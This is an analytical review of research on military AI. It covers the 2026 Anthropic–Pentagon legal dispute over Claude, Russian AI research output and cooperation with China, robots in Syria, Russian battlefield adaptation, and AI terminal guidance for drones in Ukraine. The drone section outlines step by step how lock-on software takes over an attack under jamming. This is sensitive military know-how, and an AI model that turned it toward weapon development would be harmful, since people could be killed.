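Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal district judge in northern California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, Claude. Her order still allows the Pentagon to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a narrower case under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk.

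On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still expected the court to agree, because it had reversed other rulings that had favoured the government.

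The military began moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. By 10 September it had moved 90 percent of that work, as Constantin reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). It planned to move the rest by October and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

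In their 2022 advice, Nurkin and Konaev mostly worried that the Pentagon was too slow, but in 2026 it replaced one of its main AI suppliers within months. They also assumed that the Pentagon would set standards and vendors would meet them, but Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon used its model. None of their three recommendations covers how far a vendor should be able to do that. Agreeing on priorities would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about who decides which uses are acceptable, not about whether the model was useful.

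Konaev's work on trust suggests another problem with replacing Claude. People who had learned when they could rely on it now have to learn the same about other models, and if the Pentagon changes suppliers quickly, they may never get enough experience with any of the new ones.

### Russian research papers

Russia publishes much less about its military programmes, so Konaev studied its scientific papers. In *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, Konaev and Dunham (2020) counted 7,095 English-language AI papers with at least one author at a Russian institution. American researchers published 271,464 in the same period and Chinese researchers 262,112, about 38 and 37 times as many. But Russian output increased more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018.

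Researchers often disagree about which papers count as AI, so Konaev and Dunham used an automated classifier instead of sorting papers by hand or relying on a list of keywords. The classifier was based on arXiv, an online repository of preprints, which provided a working definition of AI research. They applied it to Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scholarly publications, and used the database's subject scores to assign each paper to one main field. They also checked another database, Dimensions, and found only 33 papers by Russian-affiliated authors that the first had missed, so the count of English-language papers seems fairly complete.

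The limit to English is a bigger problem. When the researchers searched the database for the Russian terms for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", they found very few papers, perhaps because it covered few Russian journals. Russian companies also had less reason than universities to publish in international journals. Konaev and Dunham call Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, the pivotal company in Russian AI, but it is not among the 20 leading institutions. The search company Yandex is on the list, with 135 papers.

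Some of the growth may come from work that Russians would otherwise have published in Russia or not at all. In 2013 the government began pressing leading universities to publish more in international journals, under a programme to get five of them into the world's top 100. The annual number of AI papers rose from 673 in 2014 to 1,003 in 2015. AI research was expanding everywhere at the time, so the programme cannot explain all of the increase.

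Secrecy is the main reason not to use the count as a measure of military strength. Russian rules prohibit researchers from publishing work that has military applications or counts as a state secret. In 2015 the journal *Nature* reported that the security service was vetting papers at Moscow State University even when they had no obvious military use, though university officials denied it. The defence ministry was also leading much of the country's work on new technology. A deputy minister said it had 388 research institutions, 279 of them in military schools, and that most of those 279 were working on AI, robotics and similar fields. Little of that work is likely to appear in English-language journals.

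Even if these omissions meant that the true number of Russian papers in open research was ten times higher, American researchers would still have published almost four times as many. But an army does not need a large scientific literature to use AI, especially if it can adapt what others have built. Konaev and Dunham point out that Russia interfered effectively in foreign elections without being a "cyber superpower".

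### Chinese help for Russia

If Russia lacks the people, money and chips to compete alone, China is an obvious source of help. The two governments declared 2020 and 2021 years of scientific and technological cooperation, which alarmed some American observers. Konaev and five colleagues tested the idea in *Headline or Trend Line?*, which CSET published in August 2021.

The study found 296 English-language AI papers that Chinese and Russian researchers wrote together between 2010 and 2019. That was under 0.1 percent of China's AI papers and about 2 percent of Russia's. The annual number was 14 times higher in 2019 than in 2010, but it started very low. Chinese researchers wrote nearly 129 times as many AI papers with Americans as with Russians. The study's ratios imply that Russian researchers also wrote more with Americans, about two and a half papers for every one with Chinese researchers.

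Counts of Russian papers also depend heavily on the database. If 296 papers were about 2 percent of Russia's output, that output was around 15,000 papers, roughly twice the 7,095 that Konaev and Dunham found. One additional year is unlikely to explain the difference, so the later study probably drew on a broader collection of publications.

The investment figures are less steady. Between 2016 and 2019, the researchers found 12 deals worth $879 million, plus five of undisclosed value. Of the $879 million, $517 million came in 2017. The annual total then fell to $100 million in 2018 and $80 million in 2019. There were no disclosed deals in 2020, but by January 2021 that year's total had already passed $300 million. CSET describes an increase from 2016 to 2021. But with so few deals, the trend depends heavily on the years one compares, and a single large purchase could reverse it.

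Most of the investment went from Russia to China, so it is poor evidence that China was building up Russian AI. Russian investors put money into Chinese e-commerce, self-driving technology and medical robotics, while Chinese investors in Russia preferred internet services, telecommunications, robotics and facial recognition. The researchers concluded that the partnership was growing but still small, and fell short of what the two governments had announced. That was a reasonable reading of the public record, although research papers and private deals would not show cooperation between defence ministries or sales of components.

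Sanctions after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine made components more important. That year, Nurkin and Konaev predicted that Russia would become increasingly dependent on China for microelectronics and fall further behind the United States. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that Russia adapts freely downloadable foreign models, which fits the second prediction but supports the first less clearly. Adapting a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so Russia can do it with fewer advanced chips, and the models come from American and European developers as well as Chinese ones.

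Downloadable models have also made the 2021 measures in *Headline or Trend Line?* less useful. A Russian engineer can adapt a Chinese model for the army without a Chinese co-author or investor, so a researcher who repeated the paper's counts would miss this help.

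## What the wars in Syria and Ukraine show about Russian AI and autonomy

Russia's small research output and modest collaboration with China are poor guides to what its soldiers use in combat. Konaev has also followed what Russia tried in Syria and then in Ukraine. This evidence is more direct than a count of papers, but much of it comes from officials, manufacturers and soldiers who may have reasons to exaggerate, and it goes out of date quickly. Konaev's September 2023 paper for CNA on AI in Ukraine was not consulted for this account.

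### Robots for city fighting

In their July 2019 article, Konaev and Bendett start with Russia's experience of fighting in cities. Since the mid-1990s, Russia had sent troops into urban areas in Chechnya, Dagestan, Georgia, Ukraine and Syria, losing many soldiers and a lot of money and political support. Russian strategists expected much future fighting to be in cities too. Machines that could scout, move through dangerous streets and help aim weapons had the potential to reduce these losses.

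The Russian army tried out unmanned systems in Syria. The remote-controlled Uran-6 cleared mines, and two smaller vehicles, Scarab and Sphera, went ahead to observe. Drones probably mattered more. They let Russian forces watch their enemies at night and correct artillery fire, which the defence ministry regarded as unprecedented.

In May 2018, the Russian military revealed that it had tested the Uran-9, an armed and armoured ground vehicle about the size of a small tank. A month later, officials admitted that the vehicle had failed on its first mission in near-urban combat in Syria. Its operator had trouble understanding the battlefield from its sensor data. The military concluded that for the time being it should use such vehicles only to breach defences and attack stationary targets. It later claimed to have solved the main problems, and was supposedly taking the Uran-9 into service from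 January 2019.

Konaev and Bendett thought the failure pointed to a need for a "smart" system that could make sense of its surroundings, perhaps with limited use of AI. Better cameras or a better display might also have helped. If an AI system interpreted the scene, the operator would then have to judge when to believe it.

The article covers many other systems, at very different stages:

| Status in July 2019 | Systems |
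|---|---|
| Worked in Syria | Uran-6, Scarab and Sphera ground vehicles; observation drones |
| Failed in Syria | Uran-9 |
| Possibly used or tested in combat | Leer-3, a drone system that jams phone masts and can message up to 6,000 phones; a camera fired from a flare gun |
| In development | Shturm, a robot for city fighting on a tank chassis; Nerehta, a vehicle for testing military AI |
| Announced | AI to link air defences, coordinate weapons in Crimea and sort satellite images; powered exoskeletons |

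Nearly all the AI that Konaev and Bendett describe was still planned, and they describe none in the systems that had worked. They also note that a network linking soldiers, drones and jammers would depend on secure communications, and that Russia might prefer to leave city fighting to allied militias, as it largely had in Syria.

The war in Ukraine has borne out their interest in drones. A senior officer in Russia's uncrewed forces said that drones carried out up to 80 percent of all fire missions, according to a 2026 study of Russian command by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Ground robots have also returned, most visibly on the Ukrainian side. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and small drones and no infantry, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities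 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. People controlled all of the machines remotely. By February 2026 machines were holding more and more of Ukraine's front line, according to Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026). Ukraine used them mainly because it was short of soldiers, rather than because of the special difficulty of fighting in cities.

### The forecast on information operations

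Konaev and Bendett also expected Russia to use AI for propaganda and deception. In earlier Russian campaigns, people had set up the fake accounts by hand, but AI could create them automatically, tailor messages to particular groups and vary the wording enough to escape detection. It could also produce a forged video of American troops committing atrocities, which might start unrest in a city before anyone could disprove it.

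They gave an example of how Russia might combine such deception with force. In eastern Ukraine, soldiers' families received texts saying their sons had been killed. The families called or texted the soldiers, who then received messages urging them to retreat. Artillery struck where phone activity had risen. None of this required AI, but AI could help an army do it to many more people at once.

This forecast is harder to check than the one about drones because it was mainly about Western troops fighting in cities, and the large war that followed was between Russia and Ukraine. In March 2023, about a year into that war, Konaev and Daniels credited Ukraine with effective information operations. CSIS found that Russian specialists considered their military's text-analysis AI early and experimental. But that finding concerns software for headquarters, and propagandists can use a downloadable model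 without waiting for the army to approve it.

### "Lumbering", then "getting better"

In *Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia* (Foreign Affairs, March 2023), published after 13 months of full-scale war, Konaev and Daniels argued that Ukraine's great strength was its ability to adapt. Its soldiers had moved quickly from shoulder-fired missiles to HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and used it against Russian command posts and ammunition depots. They had also found new uses for military and commercial drones.

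They wrote that Russia had shown little openness to new tactics or technology. Poor leadership and low morale slowed its recovery from the failed attempt to take Kyiv, and its strategy still relied mostly on more men and firepower. They found this surprising because Russian forces had been fairly skillful in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and in Syria from 2015. They acknowledged that Russia had somewhat improved its logistics and coordination.

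Six months later, in *The Russians Are Getting Better* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Konaev and Daniels changed their emphasis and told Western governments to expect a war of attrition. Ukraine's summer counteroffensive had taken three months to penetrate some of the Russian lines in the south-east. They reviewed several explanations for the slow progress, including late Western weapons deliveries, which gave Russia time to lay mines, and Western training that prepared Ukrainians for fast offensives. They also argued that Russia had learned, through a process that was "slow, painful, expensive, and cumbersome" (quoted by the Atlantic Council) but was producing results.

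The second article corrects the March article more than it contradicts it, but a reader who had only that first one would have been poorly prepared for what happened that summer.

### How much Russia learned

After two years of war, Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, distinguished two kinds of adaptation in *Russia's Adaptation Advantage*. Tactical adaptation is learning on the battlefield, while strategic adaptation includes how a state uses its resources. Ukraine was better at tactical adaptation but struggled to spread lessons across its forces. Russia learned more slowly from its front-line units because its officers were reluctant to report failure, but it could then spread a lesson through the whole army and its large defence industry. The text of his article in New Kontinent, *Early in the War, Moscow Struggled to Shift Gears*, gives examples such as improvised armour on vehicles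 and less time between finding a target and striking it. Ryan thought strategic adaptation mattered most for winning wars, and he expected Russia to keep improving.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia adapts military strategy, posing new challenges for Ukraine and Western allies* (2025) summarises an October 2025 article by Dara Massicot, who studies the Russian military. It reports that by early 2023 Moscow had built a system for learning from combat that involved arms makers, universities and soldiers of all ranks. The version that UFPA reposted also mentions bulletins, workshops, conferences and more than 20 commissions in Moscow that turn recommendations into practice. If Massicot's dates are right, the system already existed when Konaev and Daniels called Russia lumbering, but its results were not yet easy to see from outside. This is a general difficulty with using an army's latest performance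 to judge its ability to learn.

In *Russia's Selective Adaptation*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Fabrizio Minniti and Giangiuseppe Pili accept that Russia learns quickly in tactics and technology. For example, Russian drones and long-range weapons now systematically hit roads, railways and bridges up to 100 kilometres behind the front. But Minniti and Pili argue that Russia rarely turns local successes into decisive ones, because it has hardly changed how it commands its forces.

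They give a political reason for this. The Kremlin sees initiative by junior commanders as a potential threat, so it rewards obedience and punishes officers who act without permission. Officers therefore tell their superiors what they want to hear. Russia also lacks professional sergeants with real authority, which leaves lieutenants overstretched and pushes decisions up to more senior officers. More drones do not solve these problems, and may make them worse by finding more targets than headquarters can rank and coordinate.

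This is largely compatible with Ryan's view that high-level adaptation was Russia's strength. An army can issue a good drone to every brigade, and teach everyone to use it, without letting brigade commanders decide more for themselves. A Carnegie Endowment study (2024) found a similar split in 2023, when Russian units adapted fairly quickly in drones and electronic warfare but could not manoeuvre in large formations.

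Analysts disagree mainly about whether spreading new tools is enough to win. By mid-2026 the evidence favoured the sceptics. Kofman's *The Next Russia Threat* (2026) described Russian forces as visibly struggling, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's War of Self-Destruction* (2026) judged that Ukraine was increasingly able to sustain a war of attrition. Russia may have kept learning and still struggled, because Ukraine was learning too, and Ryan had made his warning conditional on a weak Western response. Minniti and Pili themselves considered the outcome unresolved.

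Taken together, the two articles by Konaev and Daniels hold up fairly well. The first is more accurate about Russia's command than about its technology, and in the second they allow for progress they had underestimated.

### AI in Russian command

In 2019 Konaev and Bendett thought that a control system using AI to coordinate soldiers, drones and jammers could give Russia an advantage, and they identified secure communications as the critical condition. Russia had been working towards a single automated command system since the early 2000s but had not fielded a complete version by early 2026. CSIS attributes this more to poor organisation than to poor technology. State institutes that were good at building missiles were slow at developing software, and they often started without complete information about users' needs. An earlier system for front-line units had reached production by 2018,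 but it then suffered from unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming.

Soldiers improvised with civilian apps instead. They planned routes and marked targets with AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, until someone circulated a copy containing spyware in early 2025. They also shared drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers, and many kept using it after Russia banned it in 2024.

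Developers then built Russian replacements. The most successful is Glaz/Groza, which appeared in pilot form in early 2024 and was fairly widespread by August 2025. A drone operator marks a target with a crosshair. The software works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, which calculates how to aim the gun. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and the software calculates a correction. This has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

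Going by CSIS's description, however, these steps are mostly automated rather than autonomous. The aiming calculation uses stored firing tables, and people find the target and fire the gun. Glaz/Groza is therefore good evidence that Russia can adapt, but weak evidence that it has mastered AI.

Russian specialists rate AI for image and sound recognition at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, but AI for text analysis at only 1 to 3. Russian military writings describe a future system that would forecast losses and the speed of an advance and suggest courses of action, but leave decisions to commanders. In mid-2025 the defence minister ordered a database of drone strikes, which also supplies video for training AI. Earlier that year Russian military scholars estimated that their army was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

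Russia may have advanced further in using AI to plan long-range strikes. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a senior Ukrainian air defence commander expressed concern that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities. AI could greatly shorten the planning for each attack. This is an opponent's assessment, but planning such attacks depends less on fragile front-line communications.

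### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

AI in weapons in Ukraine is most commonly used for a narrower task than command. Both sides use small first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using video from the drone's camera. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that these missions typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and 30 to 50 percent of the time even with very skilled pilots.

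The last few hundred metres are the hardest. Portable jammers around valuable equipment can cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres, and hills or buildings can block the signal. The video may also arrive two or three seconds late, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres in that time.

Ukrainian companies sell a small camera and computer that take over at this point. One version costs about $50 to $100. CSIS's descriptions of two such products suggest the following sequence:

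1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by radio. If jamming interrupts the link on the way, one of the products can hold height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through.
2. The pilot searches the video, finds a target and confirms it on an enlarged part of the picture.
3. The pilot flips a switch. The software draws a square around the target and takes control, ideally before the drone comes within range of the jammer.
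4. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another steers. A neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as the drone approaches.
5. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small adjustments. If it fails, the drone carries on and strikes.

CSIS puts the success rate with this guidance at 70 to 80 percent. At that rate, an army needs fewer than two drones on average for one hit, compared with about seven to ten at 10 to 15 percent. But these rates are estimates from interviews, some with manufacturers, not results from a controlled comparison. The gain is also smaller for the best pilots. A hit does not always destroy the target, because the software can usually guide a drone to a tank but not to a particular weak point on it.

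In this sequence the software only has to track an object that a person has picked out. To choose its own target, a drone would have to tell a military truck from a civilian one, or a working gun from a decoy. This is riskier than tracking, where a mistake usually just wastes a drone, because a wrong choice can kill the wrong people.

Target recognition makes this distinction less clear. Some Ukrainian software can detect vehicles and people from about a kilometre away and suggest them to the pilot as targets. The pilot still decides, but if he can barely see what the software has marked, he is exposed to automation bias and may just be approving its selection. Soldiers can learn to use these systems in 30 minutes to a day, which is useful in a war but leaves little time to learn under what conditions the software fails.

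Other drones automate a different part of the flight. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi can fly parts of its route by itself, but people mostly control its final approach. Ranking the two types by how autonomous they are would therefore be misleading.

### Autonomy by late 2026

Using evidence up to December 2024, CSIS concluded that autonomy in the strict sense was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it produced that year.

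Reports from 2026 describe much wider use of AI but do not clearly overturn that conclusion. In June, according to Hunder, pilots still flew most drones, and Ukraine kept to the principle that a human takes part in combat decisions. In September the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI could navigate, recognise targets and correct a drone's course under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator. By November AI was helping to fly a growing share of both sides' drones, according to Fuchs's *KI am Schlachtfeld* (2026).

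In the period CSIS studied, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law was already producing guidance for the final approach and testing software that would find targets by itself. It hoped that pilots would eventually only have to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. In October 2026 the company demonstrated its current drone for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot selected a moving car, waited for the lock and let go of the controls, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone. The company's founder said such technology could also choose a target, but his staff said that humans do the choosing.

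A demonstration for journalists cannot show what every unit does at the front. According to the headline of a Radio Svoboda report by Martyshchenko from about the same time, AI now finds and strikes targets without an operator. The report's summary, however, describes AI that detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square. This is target recognition, which does not by itself remove the pilot's decision. Some units may already use AI to strike without that decision, but these reports do not establish it.

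Jamming gives both armies a reason to try letting drones choose their own targets. Automated guidance over the last stretch of flight helps only if the pilot can still see the target when he has to choose it. If jammers cut the video before then, the drone must either abandon the attack or choose a target itself. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned in 2026 that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

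### The companies behind the software

Private firms developed much of this technology. In *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024), Konaev worried that these tools would spread to other users, including adversaries. She also noted that most companies in Ukraine said they shared American security goals, and asked what would happen when they did not. The article is largely about Palantir, an American data company that gave Ukraine its software for free. The software combines satellite images, drone video and other reports to suggest targets, and the company's chief executive said it was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine.

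The first concern looks well founded. Ukrainian developers build on openly available software, and opponents can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, according to CSIS. Encryption slows the spread of the AI software by making it harder to copy, but it doesn't prevent others from developing their own. Ukraine has also created a project to share battlefield data with allied countries so they can train their systems.

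Evidence on the second concern is more mixed. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study found that technology companies increasingly tell armed forces what the ideal battlefield should look like, instead of waiting for orders, and that some tried to shape Ukraine's intelligence requirements. That shows influence and dependence, but not that a company acted against American aims. Anthropic and the Pentagon clearly disagreed in their 2026 dispute, but Anthropic wanted stricter limits on military AI than the government did.
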